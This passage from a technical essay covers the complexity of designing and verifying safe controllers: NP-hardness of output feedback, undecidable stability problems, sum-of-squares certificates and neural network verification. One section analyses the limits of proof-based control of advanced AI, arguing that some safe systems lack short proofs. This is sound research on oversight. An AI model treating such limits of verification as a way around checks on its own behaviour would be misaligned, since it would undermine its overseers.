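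Without constraints, the solution is even a formula. The linear-quadratic regulator minimises a sum of terms $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues and those of $R$ are positive. The lowest cost still to come is a quadratic form $x_t^\top P_t x_t$. Starting from the final cost matrix $P_T$ and working backwards, one computes

$$K_t = (R + B^\top P_{t+1} B)^{-1} B^\top P_{t+1} A, \qquad P_t = Q + A^\top P_{t+1}(A - BK_t),$$

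and the best action is $u_t = -K_t x_t$. For $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ with cost $x_t^2 + u_t^2$ and a long horizon, $P_t$ approaches the golden ratio, 1.618, and $K_t$ approaches 0.618. Each action then removes about 62 per cent of the remaining distance to the target. The computation takes one round of matrix arithmetic per step, and the result is a policy for all states.

Engineers commonly use linear model predictive control (MPC) when the constraints are linear. At each time step, the controller solves the convex quadratic program for the next few steps, applies the first action, observes the new state and solves the program again. Linear MPC can keep a robot with linear dynamics inside a corridor, since a corridor is convex, but it cannot directly represent the requirement to stay outside a disc.

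### Controllers that see only part of the state

Finding a controller may be hard even for a linear system if the controller sees only part of the state. In static output feedback, the system is $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, and the controller receives only the measurements $y = Cx$. It applies the input $u = Ky$ with a fixed matrix $K$, the gain, so the controlled system obeys $\dot{x} = (A + BKC)x$. The task is to decide whether some $K$ makes this system stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of $A + BKC$ have negative real parts. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the system leaves every bounded safe set from almost every starting state.

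For example, suppose a cart's acceleration equals the applied force. If the controller measures only the position $p$ and applies the force $kp$, the eigenvalues are the two square roots of $k$. A positive $k$ makes one eigenvalue positive, and a negative $k$ makes the cart oscillate forever, so no gain $k$ stabilizes the cart. If the controller also measures the velocity $v$, the force $-p - 2v$ brings the cart to rest at the origin.

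When $C$ is the identity matrix, the controller sees the whole state, and finding a gain is easy. The matrix $A + BK$ is stable exactly when some symmetric matrix $P$ with positive eigenvalues makes all eigenvalues of

$$(A + BK)P + P(A + BK)^\top$$

negative. The product $KP$ of two unknowns makes this condition nonconvex, but replacing it with a new unknown $L$ turns the search into a semidefinite program, and $K = LP^{-1}$ recovers the gain. With partial measurements the product is $KCP$, and for a given $L$ and $P$ there may be no $K$ with $KCP = L$.

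For decades, it was an open question whether output feedback had an efficient method of its own. *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 1995 survey called this "the most often mentioned specific open problem" in the theory of systems and control. In 1997 Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved NP-hardness for gains whose entries must lie in prescribed intervals. *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* (Löfberg, 2026) explains that little follows from this about unrestricted gains, because the same interval limits make even full state feedback NP-hard.

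Ahmadi and colleagues settled the question in September 2026 by proving that the problem is strongly NP-hard even for systems with a single output, in both continuous and discrete time. They reduce 3SAT to the problem in two steps, using the entries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the gain to represent truth values, with $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false.

In the first step they construct a small system with four state variables for every variable and every clause of the formula, and ask for one gain that stabilises all of them. To each small system they assign a symmetric matrix that has no negative eigenvalue if the system is stable. Its top left entry is then also nonnegative. For variable $i$ and for a clause, these conditions are

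$$3x_i^2 - 1 \ge 0, \qquad 3 + 2(y_1 + y_2 + y_3) \ge 0,$$

where each $y$ is the entry for one of the clause's three variables, with its sign reversed if the clause negates that variable. The gain can contain any real numbers, but the condition on the left keeps each $x_i$ at least 0.577 away from zero, so its sign defines a truth value. If these truth values made a clause false, all three $y$ would be at most $-0.577$ and the expression on the right would be at most $-0.46$, which the condition forbids. The signs therefore satisfy every clause. Conversely, a satisfying assignment of $\pm 1$ makes the clause expressions 1, 5 or 9, and Ahmadi and colleagues show that it stabilises all the small systems.

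The second step merges the small systems into one, because stabilising many systems with one gain is a different problem from stabilising a single system. The merged system's only output is the sum of the small systems' outputs, so feedback couples them and could make them disturb one another. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this by spacing the small systems' parameters so widely that each has a very different natural frequency. They then prove a "gluing lemma" about the merged system's matrix. Its diagonal blocks have the same top left entries as the separate matrices, so a stabilising gain still gives a satisfying assignment. For a satisfying assignment, the rest of the matrix differs so little from the separate ones that all its eigenvalues stay positive, and the merged system is stable. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a system with 2,000 state variables, 100 inputs and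 one output. The system's coefficients stay small, so the problem is strongly NP-hard.

AI played a large part in this proof. Ahmadi and colleagues write that on 2 August 2026 they realised that ChatGPT 5.6 could prove NP-hardness in a single attempt. Its proof was long and hard to verify, and it used techniques they did not know. They worked with the model to simplify the proof, proposed other techniques, checked the resulting arguments and replaced some with their own. The published version uses only basic matrix analysis and linear systems theory.

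Two other proofs appeared at about the same time. Löfberg reduces from Betweenness, the problem of ordering a set of elements when some of them must lie between two others. Barkai and Shames (2026), in *On the NP-Hardness of Unconstrained Static Output Feedback Stabilization*, reduce from subset sum, using a construction they had been developing for about a year. For the subset-sum instance above, it gives a system with one input, four outputs and 43 state variables, built from five blocks. Each of the first four blocks is stable only if its gain lies within 0.005 of 1 or 2, and the fifth is stable only if $3k_1 + 5k_2 + 8k_3 + 9k_4$ lies within 0.25 of 39. A gain near 2 means the corresponding number is in the subset, and a gain near 1 means it is not. The target is 39 because leaving out every number gives 25, and the chosen numbers must add 14. The gains $(1, 2, 1, 2)$ correspond to the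 solution 5 + 9.

Liu (2026) proved in *Computational complexity of static output feedback stabilization* that the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even for systems with two inputs. QCQP feasibility is complete for the same class, so each problem reduces to the other in polynomial time. Liu also proved that stabilization can be solved in polynomial time if the eigenvalues depend only on a fixed number of combinations of the gain's entries, as when a designer has to tune three gains for a large machine.

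All these theorems concern controllers without memory, which compute the action from the current measurement alone. A controller with memory can estimate the cart's velocity from successive positions. If a controller with memory can stabilise a linear system, classical control theory gives an efficient way to construct one. The hardness therefore applies to policies that map the current observation directly to an action, as some end-to-end policies do.

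### Gains that are too long to write down

Ahmadi and colleagues also found an obstacle that would remain even if P = NP. For every $n$ they construct a system with $8n + 12$ state variables and small integer coefficients that has a stabilising gain. However, every such gain has an entry $x_n$ with

$$0 < x_n \le \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2^{-2^n}.$$

This bound comes from repeated squaring. For the system to be stable, the first in a sequence of scaled gain entries must be at most $\frac12$, and each later entry must be at most the square of the one before it. The last entry, $x_n$, still cannot be zero, because one part of the system would then oscillate forever without losing energy. Written as a fraction, $x_n$ has a denominator of more than $2^n$ bits. For $n = 40$, the system has 332 state variables and the denominator has over a trillion bits. Because the denominator's length grows exponentially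 with $n$, no polynomial-time algorithm can write out this gain.

This obstacle matters less for engineering than for complexity theory. A physical controller could not realise such a gain, and rounding the tiny entry to zero would lose stability. An engineer would not want a controller with so little margin for error, and would have reason to treat the system as one that static feedback cannot stabilise.

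### One gain for a changing system

Full observation makes it easy to stabilise a fixed linear system, but it may not help if the system changes over time. In *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022) study systems of the form $x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is a disturbance. They consider policies $u_t = Kx_t$ that use the same gain $K$ at all times. They reduce MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible, to finding the best such gain. Even approximating the best gain is therefore hard, even when there are no disturbances and the algorithm knows all the matrices and costs in advance.

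The construction treats the clauses one after another, in episodes of $n + 2$ steps for a formula with $n$ variables. The state has $n + 1$ coordinates, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. A 1 in coordinate $t$ means that the system is at variable $t$, and a 1 in the last coordinate means that an earlier action has satisfied the clause. The action is $(1, 0)$ for true and $(0, 1)$ for false. Column $t$ of $K$ is the action at variable $t$, and since $K$ stays the same in every episode, its columns form one truth assignment for the whole formula. The policy earns a reward of 1 in each episode where an action satisfies the clause, so an assignment that satisfies $k$ clauses has a total cost of $-k$.

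Minasyan and colleagues state the theorem for convex costs, but the costs in their construction are not convex. They contain the term $-u_1(1 - s)$, where $u_1$ is the first component of the action and $s$ is the last coordinate of the state. This term is 0 at $(u_1, s) = (0, 1)$ and $-1$ at $(1, 0)$. At the midpoint it is $-\frac14$, but a convex function could be no higher there than the average of the two values, $-\frac12$. The proof therefore does not establish hardness for convex costs. Giving the reward once per episode, in proportion to $s$, might repair the proof, because this part of the cost would then be linear.

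The hardness depends on $K$ being the same at all times. If the controller could choose each action freely, known linear dynamics and convex costs would give a convex program. With a fixed $K$ and no disturbances, the state after two steps is $(A_2 + B_2K)(A_1 + B_1K)x_1$, which contains products of the unknown entries of $K$, and every further step raises the degree. Many control theorists avoid these products by making the action a linear function of past disturbances instead of the state, which makes the costs convex in the policy's parameters. For systems that do not change over time, such policies can approximate any linear feedback policy as closely as desired. Minasyan and colleagues show that this fails for changing systems, where the best feedback policy can have zero cost while the cost of every disturbance-based policy grows in proportion to time.

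### Undecidable problems over unbounded time

The control problems so far are decidable, but without a time limit even simple systems can give rise to undecidable ones. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, study systems that switch between linear rules according to the sign of one linear function of the state:

$$x_{t+1} = A_{\operatorname{sgn}(c^\top x_t)} \, x_t + b u_t.$$

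There are three matrices, $A_+$, $A_0$ and $A_-$, and $u_t$ is a single number. A system is null-controllable if the controller can steer it from every state to the origin in finitely many steps. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an ordinary linear system is null-controllable, but Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide this for these sign systems.

The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, makes the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words. For the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking both in order gives "aba" on each side. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm solves all instances, and the problem is undecidable even with only seven pairs. It reduces to matrix mortality, the problem of deciding whether some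 product of two given integer matrices $B_0$ and $B_1$, in any order and of any length, is the zero matrix.

To turn mortality into a control problem, Blondel and Tsitsiklis use a state with two parts, a number $z$ and a vector $y$. The action sets the next value of $z$, and the sign of $z$ determines whether $B_0$ or $B_1$ multiplies $y$, so the controller can choose the order of the matrices freely after the first step. If some product of the matrices is zero, applying it brings every $y$ to the origin. Conversely, if the controller can steer every state to the origin, some product sends the first unit vector to zero, a further product sends the image of the second unit vector to zero, and so on. Their combined product sends every vector to zero, so the matrices are mortal. The construction shows that it is undecidable whether the controller can steer every state to the origin in systems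 with 49 state variables. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also show that, with 22 state variables, it is undecidable whether the controller can steer the system from one given state to another.

With a limit of $T$ steps, an algorithm could decide mortality by trying all products of up to $T$ matrices, which takes exponential time. Without that limit, the problem is undecidable because no computable bound exists on how long a successful sequence might be. Unlike NP-hardness, undecidability does not depend on P ≠ NP.

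Undecidability also appears in linear systems with limits on their variables. Let $\operatorname{sat}$ replace every coordinate above 1 with 1 and every coordinate below $-1$ with $-1$. In 2001 Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide, for every matrix $A$, whether the origin is globally asymptotically stable for $x_{t+1} = \operatorname{sat}(Ax_t)$. This property means that every trajectory converges to the origin and that trajectories starting near it stay near it. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, extends the theorem to linear MPC with a short calculation. The system is $x_{t+1} = 2Ax_t + u_t$, and the controller looks one step ahead. It minimises $\|u_t\|^2 + \|x_{t+1}\|^2$ while keeping every coordinate of $x_{t+1}$ between $-1$ and 1. Substituting $u_t = x_{t+1} - 2Ax_t$ gives

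$$\|x_{t+1} - 2Ax_t\|^2 + \|x_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\|x_{t+1} - Ax_t\|^2 + 2\|Ax_t\|^2.$$

The best next state is the point in the box closest to $Ax_t$, which is $\operatorname{sat}(Ax_t)$. The controlled system is therefore the saturated system from 2001.

This controller solves an easy convex program at each step, and the hard constraint always holds by construction. If the box is the safe set, the controller is provably safe, but no general algorithm can determine whether such a controller always brings the system to its goal. Löfberg also proves that this question is undecidable for systems with only three state variables and six inputs, when the number of constraints can grow.

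Stability can be undecidable even for smooth systems. In 1976 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide stability when the equations of motion are polynomials. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, used AI systems to prove that none can when stability means that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it. A version of the proof has been verified in Lean. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, prove that global asymptotic stability is also undecidable, even when every term has degree three. For these systems, an algorithm can confirm stability by searching through increasingly complicated certificates, because every stable system has one, but the search never ends if the system is unstable. The same paper also reports a proof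 that no algorithm can decide whether a controller can steer a polynomial system from every state to every other. For this problem, no procedure can even confirm every case where the answer is yes.

These theorems rule out a single algorithm that works for every system in a class, but engineers can still choose systems and controllers for which the answer is known. In linear MPC, they often add a condition on the last predicted state and a suitable final cost, which together guarantee stability. For controllers without these additions, Löfberg concludes that a general method must sometimes return no answer, rely on conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, or run forever on some instances.

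## Checking that a given controller is safe

If a robot moves deterministically from a known starting position, checking a plan is easy, because one simulation shows whether the planned actions take it into the disc. But a policy has to be safe from every permitted start, and there are usually infinitely many, so simulations can find a violation but cannot rule one out. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake, 2012) proves results which imply that checking can be strongly NP-hard even when finding a safe policy is trivial.

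Once the controller is fixed, the action depends only on the state, so the system follows an equation $dx/dt = f(x)$. An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays at rest. A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory. The following questions about such systems are all strongly NP-hard.

| Question | Degree of $f$ |
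|---|---|
| Does every trajectory that starts in the unit ball stay there? | 3 |
| Does every trajectory that starts in a set with a quartic boundary stay there? | 1 |
| Does every trajectory that starts in the unit ball converge to the equilibrium? | 3 |
| Do all trajectories that start near the equilibrium converge to it? | 3 |
| Do all trajectories that start near the equilibrium stay near it? | 4 |
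| Do they both stay near it and converge to it? | 4, with sines and cosines |
| Does every trajectory remain bounded? | 3 |
| Does a quadratic Lyapunov function exist near the equilibrium? | 3 |
| Do all trajectories that start near the equilibrium avoid a given obstacle? | 4 |
| Does a stabilising controller exist? | 3 |

### Keeping the state in a ball

Suppose the controller sets the velocity directly, so that $dx/dt = u$, and the state must stay in the unit ball. The policy $u = 0$ is safe. If we are given the policy $u = -\nabla p(x)$ instead, where $p$ is a quartic form (a polynomial in which every term has degree four), it is safe exactly when $p$ is never negative.

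The proof uses Euler's identity. Since every term has degree four, $p(\lambda x) = \lambda^4 p(x)$, and differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives $x^\top \nabla p(x) = 4p(x)$. The squared distance from the origin therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x\|^2 = 2x^\top \frac{dx}{dt} = -2x^\top \nabla p(x) = -8p(x).$$

If $p$ is never negative, the distance never grows and no trajectory leaves the ball. If $p$ is negative at some point, it is also negative at every positive multiple of that point, including one on the surface of the ball. A trajectory that starts there leaves immediately.

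For example, let $p = (x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2$. Since $p$ is never negative, the policy is safe. The product $x_1x_2$ stays constant along each trajectory, and the state moves along a hyperbola until it approaches one of the diagonals. From $(0.8, 0.6)$ it approaches $(0.69, 0.69)$, and its squared distance from the origin falls from 1 to 0.96.

The policy for $p = x_1^4 - 4x_1^2x_2^2 + x_2^4$ is unsafe. The polynomial is positive on the axes, and a trajectory from $(1, 0)$ moves straight toward the origin. But $p(1,1) = -2$, so $p = -\frac12$ at the boundary point $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$, and the squared distance from the origin grows there at the rate 4. The growth accelerates, and the state reaches infinity after a quarter of a unit of time. The state moves outward from about 39 per cent of the boundary points, so a few random tests would probably reveal that the policy is unsafe.

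With many variables the bad region can be tiny, and deciding whether a quartic form is ever negative is strongly NP-hard. One proof starts from independent sets. A set of vertices in a graph is independent if no edge joins two of them, and it is NP-complete to decide whether a graph has an independent set of more than $k$ vertices. For a graph with edge set $E$, let

$$p(x) = k\Big(\sum_i x_i^4 + 2\sum_{ij \in E} x_i^2x_j^2\Big) - \Big(\sum_i x_i^2\Big)^2.$$

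If the graph has an independent set of $s > k$ vertices, setting $x_i = 1$ for those vertices and $x_i = 0$ elsewhere gives $p = ks - s^2 < 0$.

Conversely, suppose the largest independent set has $m \le k$ vertices. Let each vertex have weight $x_i^2$, with $x$ scaled so that the weights add up to 1. If two neighbours both have positive weight, moving weight from one to the other changes the first bracket linearly. Moving it in at least one of the two directions therefore does not increase the bracket, and this can continue until one of the two weights is zero. Repeating this leaves all the weight on an independent set, where the bracket equals the sum of the squared weights, which is at least $1/m$. The bracket was therefore at least $1/m$ to begin with, so $p \ge k/m - 1 \ge 0$.

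So the policy is safe exactly when the graph has no independent set of more than $k$ vertices. The coefficients are at most about $2n$ for a graph with $n$ vertices, so the problem is hard in the strong sense.

The 2012 proof for sets with a quartic boundary contains a sign error. It uses the system $dx/dt = -x$ and the set where $p(x) \le 1$, and states that trajectories stay in this set exactly when $p$ is never negative. In fact, they stay in it for every $p$, because $x$ shrinks towards the origin and $p(x)$ moves towards zero. The argument works for $dx/dt = x$ and the set where $p(x) \ge -1$, so the result still holds.

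### Obstacles and Lyapunov functions

The proofs for obstacles and Lyapunov functions start from a variant of 3SAT that asks for an assignment with exactly one true entry in each clause. For the single clause "$u_1$ or $u_2$ or $u_3$", the construction gives the quartic form

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{3} x_i^2(y - x_i)^2 + y^2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - y)^2.$$

Each further clause adds a term like the last one, with $y - x_i$ in place of $x_i$ for a negated variable. $V$ is never negative. If $y = 0$, it is zero only at the origin. If $y = 1$, it is zero only when every $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and each clause has exactly one true entry, as at $(x_1, x_2, x_3, y) = (1, 0, 0, 1)$. For any other $y$, the zeros are those for $y = 1$ multiplied by $y$.

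Let $z$ contain all the variables and consider $dz/dt = -\nabla V(z)$. If no suitable assignment exists, $V$ is positive everywhere except at the origin. By the same calculation as before, $\|z\|^2$ then decreases at the rate $8V(z)$, so it is a quadratic Lyapunov function. If an assignment does exist, every point on the line through the origin and the corresponding zero of $V$ is an equilibrium. There is then no Lyapunov function of any kind, because no function can decrease along a constant trajectory.

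For the obstacle question, Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake add $z_i^4$ to the $i$-th equation. The obstacle is the set of points with nonnegative coordinates whose sum is between 1 and 2. If an assignment exists, the points that stood still now drift outwards along the line, so some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the origin hit the obstacle. If no assignment exists, the original terms dominate near the origin, and trajectories that start close enough never reach the obstacle. The proof bounds their distance from the origin by $\frac12$, which is too large when there are four or more variables, but any bound below $1/\sqrt n$ works.

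### Why a safe system may have no short proof

When one of these constructed systems is unsafe, it has a short witness. The witness is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 in the obstacle problem, and an independent set in the ball problem. For an arbitrary quartic form, a point where $p$ is negative may take too many digits to write down, as with QCQP.

By contrast, a safe controller is not guaranteed to have a short proof of safety. If every safe controller had a polynomial-length proof checkable in polynomial time, the safety problem would be in NP. Because the problem is coNP-hard, NP would then equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because P = NP would make both classes equal to P. If NP ≠ coNP, then in any fixed proof system some safe controllers have only proofs of superpolynomial length.

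This affects a well-known proposal for controlling advanced AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest that AI systems write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification, and that hardware run only programs with a valid proof. They argue that proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people could trust a proof without trusting the AI that found it. They point to a proof checker for the Metamath language that has only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

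Tegmark and Omohundro were right that AI would become much better at finding proofs, as the Lean-verified proof of the unique games conjecture shows. But a checker has to read the whole proof, and no system, however intelligent, can find a short proof where none exists. They also observe that dividing a proof into parts can make the search exponentially faster, since searching for two proofs of length $n$ takes about $2^n + 2^n$ attempts instead of $2^{2n}$. This helps only if the proof can be divided into short parts.

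They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated. This is correct if proofs may have any length. One can prove a finite machine safe by listing all its reachable states, but a machine with 300 bits of memory can have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ of them. So a system may be safe even if nobody can find a proof of manageable length.

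The objection is weaker for systems that engineers design to be provable. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend creating the program and its proof together, and expect most deployed programs not to be neural networks. A rule that admits only programs with short proofs excludes some safe programs, but it does not require a method that can check every program.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

Control engineers often look for proofs of one particular kind. A polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials, and a computer can search for such a sum efficiently. For a quartic form $p$, let $m(x)$ be the vector of all products $x_ix_j$, including the squares. Then $p$ is a sum of squares exactly when

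$$p(x) = m(x)^\top G \, m(x)$$

for some symmetric matrix $G$ without negative eigenvalues. Comparing coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of $G$, so the search is a semidefinite program. With ten variables, $m(x)$ has 55 entries.

The same method can find Lyapunov functions. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, describe the usual approach, which looks for a polynomial $V$ such that $V$ and $-dV/dt$ are both sums of squares. The unknown coefficients of $V$ enter linearly, so one semidefinite program searches for the function and the proof together. For ten equations whose terms all have degree three, the larger matrix in this program has 55 rows if $V$ has degree two, 220 if the degree is four and 5,005 if it is ten. For any fixed degree, the matrix size is polynomial in the number of variables, but it grows exponentially if the degree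 grows in proportion to that number.

The method is sound, apart from rounding errors, because a sum of squares cannot be negative. But it is incomplete, since some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares. The pentagon provides an example. Its largest independent set has two vertices, so with $k = 2$ the form

$$p(x) = \sum_i x_i^4 + 2\sum_{\text{neighbours}} x_i^2x_j^2 - 2\sum_{\text{others}} x_i^2x_j^2$$

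is never negative, and the policy $u = -\nabla p(x)$ is safe in five dimensions.

Suppose $p$ were a sum of squares of quadratic forms. Number the vertices around the ring and set $x_3 = x_5 = 0$, so that $p$ becomes $(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_4^2)^2$. Each quadratic form in the sum must vanish wherever this does, so it must reduce to a multiple of $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_4^2$. Its coefficients for $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ are then equal, and its coefficient for $x_4^2$ is their negative. The same holds for every pair of neighbours and the vertex opposite them. All five coefficients are therefore equal, and since some are also negatives of others, they are all zero. The sum of squares then has no $x_1^4$ term, but $p$ does, which is a contradiction.

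A certificate of higher degree does exist. Let $s_i$ be $x_i^2$ plus the squares for the two neighbours of $i$, minus the squares for the other two vertices. Then

$$(x_1^2 + \dots + x_5^2)\,p(x) = \sum_i x_i^2 s_i^2 + 4\sum_i x_{i-1}^2x_i^2x_{i+1}^2,$$

where the indices go around the ring. Every term on the right is a square, so $p$ cannot be negative. For larger graphs the necessary degree may be higher. If one fixed degree were always enough, semidefinite programming would decide a coNP-hard problem in polynomial time, up to questions of numerical precision.

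For Lyapunov functions, raising the degree does not always help. Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example, found with Miroslav Krstic, of a stable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y.$$

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but some first move far away from it. A trajectory that starts at $(k, k)$ reaches $(e^{k-1}, 1)$ at time $\ln k$. For $k = 10$, the first coordinate grows from 10 to about 8,100. A Lyapunov function would have to be smaller at the second point than at the first. But if a polynomial grows in every direction, its value increases exponentially with $k$ at the second point and only like a power of $k$ at the first, so no such polynomial can be a Lyapunov function. The function $\ln(1 + x^2) + y^2$ proves stability, but a search among polynomials cannot find it because it is not a polynomial.

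### Policies that are neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning produces policies that are neural networks. A network computes its output in layers of units, and many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which take a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and output $\max(0, z)$. The basic verification question is whether any input from a given set, such as a range for each sensor, leads to an output in an unsafe set. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed with a reduction from 3SAT that this question is hard. The clause "$u_1$ or not $u_2$ or $u_3$" becomes

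$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big),$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The last layer adds up the clauses, and the output counts as unsafe if the sum equals the number of clauses.

The inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the network also has to force them to be 0 or 1. The part of the original construction that should have done this does not work, because it accepts $x = \frac12$. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, replaced it with

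$$\max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. They also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the unsafe input as the witness without showing that it has a short description. Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that their weighted sum is positive. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find an unsafe input or show that none matches the list. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and proving safety is coNP-complete. The problem remains hard for networks with a single layer of ReLUs, but it is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded.

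Trying every list for a network with $N$ ReLUs takes up to $2^N$ linear programs. Modern verifiers avoid most of them by computing bounds. As an example, consider a network that turns a measurement $x$ between $-1$ and 1 into a speed

$$v = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - \tfrac12),$$

and suppose the speed must not exceed 0.6. Its true maximum is 0.5, at $x = \frac12$.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. The first ReLU is between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so $v$ is at most 1. This bound is too loose to prove safety because it ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same $x$. Linear bounds keep part of this dependence. On this range $\max(0, x)$ is at most $(x + 1)/2$, and $\max(0, x - \frac12)$ is at least $\frac14(x - \frac12)$, so $v$ is at most 0.75. The slope of $\frac14$ is the best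 one here, and some verifiers find such slopes by gradient ascent.

Since 0.75 is still too high, the verifier branches on the first ReLU. If $x \le 0$, both ReLUs are zero and so is $v$. If $x \ge 0$, the first ReLU equals $x$, and a linear lower bound with slope $\frac12$ on the second gives $v \le 0.5$. Together, the two cases prove that the speed never exceeds 0.6. Splitting and bounding in this way is called branch and bound. As *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains, the earlier Reluplex algorithm also splits a ReLU into its two cases when it cannot settle the question otherwise.

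Branch and bound can still take exponential time, but it often needs few splits. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. They proved, among other properties, that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

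### Sizes and horizons

An annual competition compares verifiers on networks that researchers submit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won both years. Researchers at Stony Brook University created the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

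The largest network in both competitions has 138 million parameters and classifies images. Its instances allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The networks for control tasks are much smaller. The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and a set of networks with safety certificates has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A network for steering an aircraft on a taxiway has 203,000 parameters, including a part that generates camera images from four inputs. The tools do not solve every instance in the competition within the time limit.

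A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, none for giving up and minus 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. The correct answer is not always clear, because many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round every result. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and no longer let a counterexample that relied on an output tolerance overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the boundary can still count as safe or unsafe depending on how the software does the computation.

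Most of these properties concern a single evaluation of a network, but a controller has to stay safe over many steps. To check $K$ steps, one can combine the policy with a model of the dynamics and chain $K$ copies together, which gives a network $K$ times as deep. Each step starts from the bounds computed for the previous one, so any looseness in the bounds accumulates.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained policies to be easy to verify with this method. They included the computed bounds in the training objective, gradually increased the horizon, and trained additional controllers for starting states where verification failed. They compared their policies with those of six other safe-learning methods on five simulated tasks.

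| Task | Verified steps | Most steps for another method | Average reward | Highest reward of another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Verification reduced reward a lot in lane following and less or not at all in the other tasks. The other methods' policies were often safe in tests even where the verifier could not prove it. For the two-dimensional quadrotor with fixed obstacles, one of these policies was safe for 50 steps from 99.3 per cent of the sampled starting states, but the verifier could not confirm this for any part of the starting region. Wu and colleagues also tested their own policies for 500 steps from ten million sampled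 starts and found no violations, but the proofs cover only the first 15 to 80 steps. The proofs also assume that the model of the dynamics, which is a ReLU network, is exact.

With a certificate, checking a single step can prove safety for unlimited time. If a Lyapunov function decreases at every step from every state where its value is below some limit, the system can never leave that region. Barrier functions similarly show that the system stays in a chosen safe set, and some controllers also use them while running. The competitions include a task of this kind for a two-dimensional quadrotor, with a neural controller, a neural Lyapunov function and a neural model of the dynamics. The network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new technique for discarding parts of the search more than halved α,β-CROWN's running time on neural Lyapunov functions.

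## Finite decision processes with hard constraints

Premise 2 also includes the claim that Markov decision processes (MDPs) with hard constraints are NP-hard because they contain QCQP. This is true of MDPs with continuous actions, since a QCQP can be encoded in a single step. When the states and actions are finite, hardness needs a separate proof, and the problem is easy to solve under some hard constraints. Below, an MDP has $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ steps and known transition probabilities. The policy should maximise the expected total reward $r$, while the constraint limits a cost $c$.

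### Limits on expected cost

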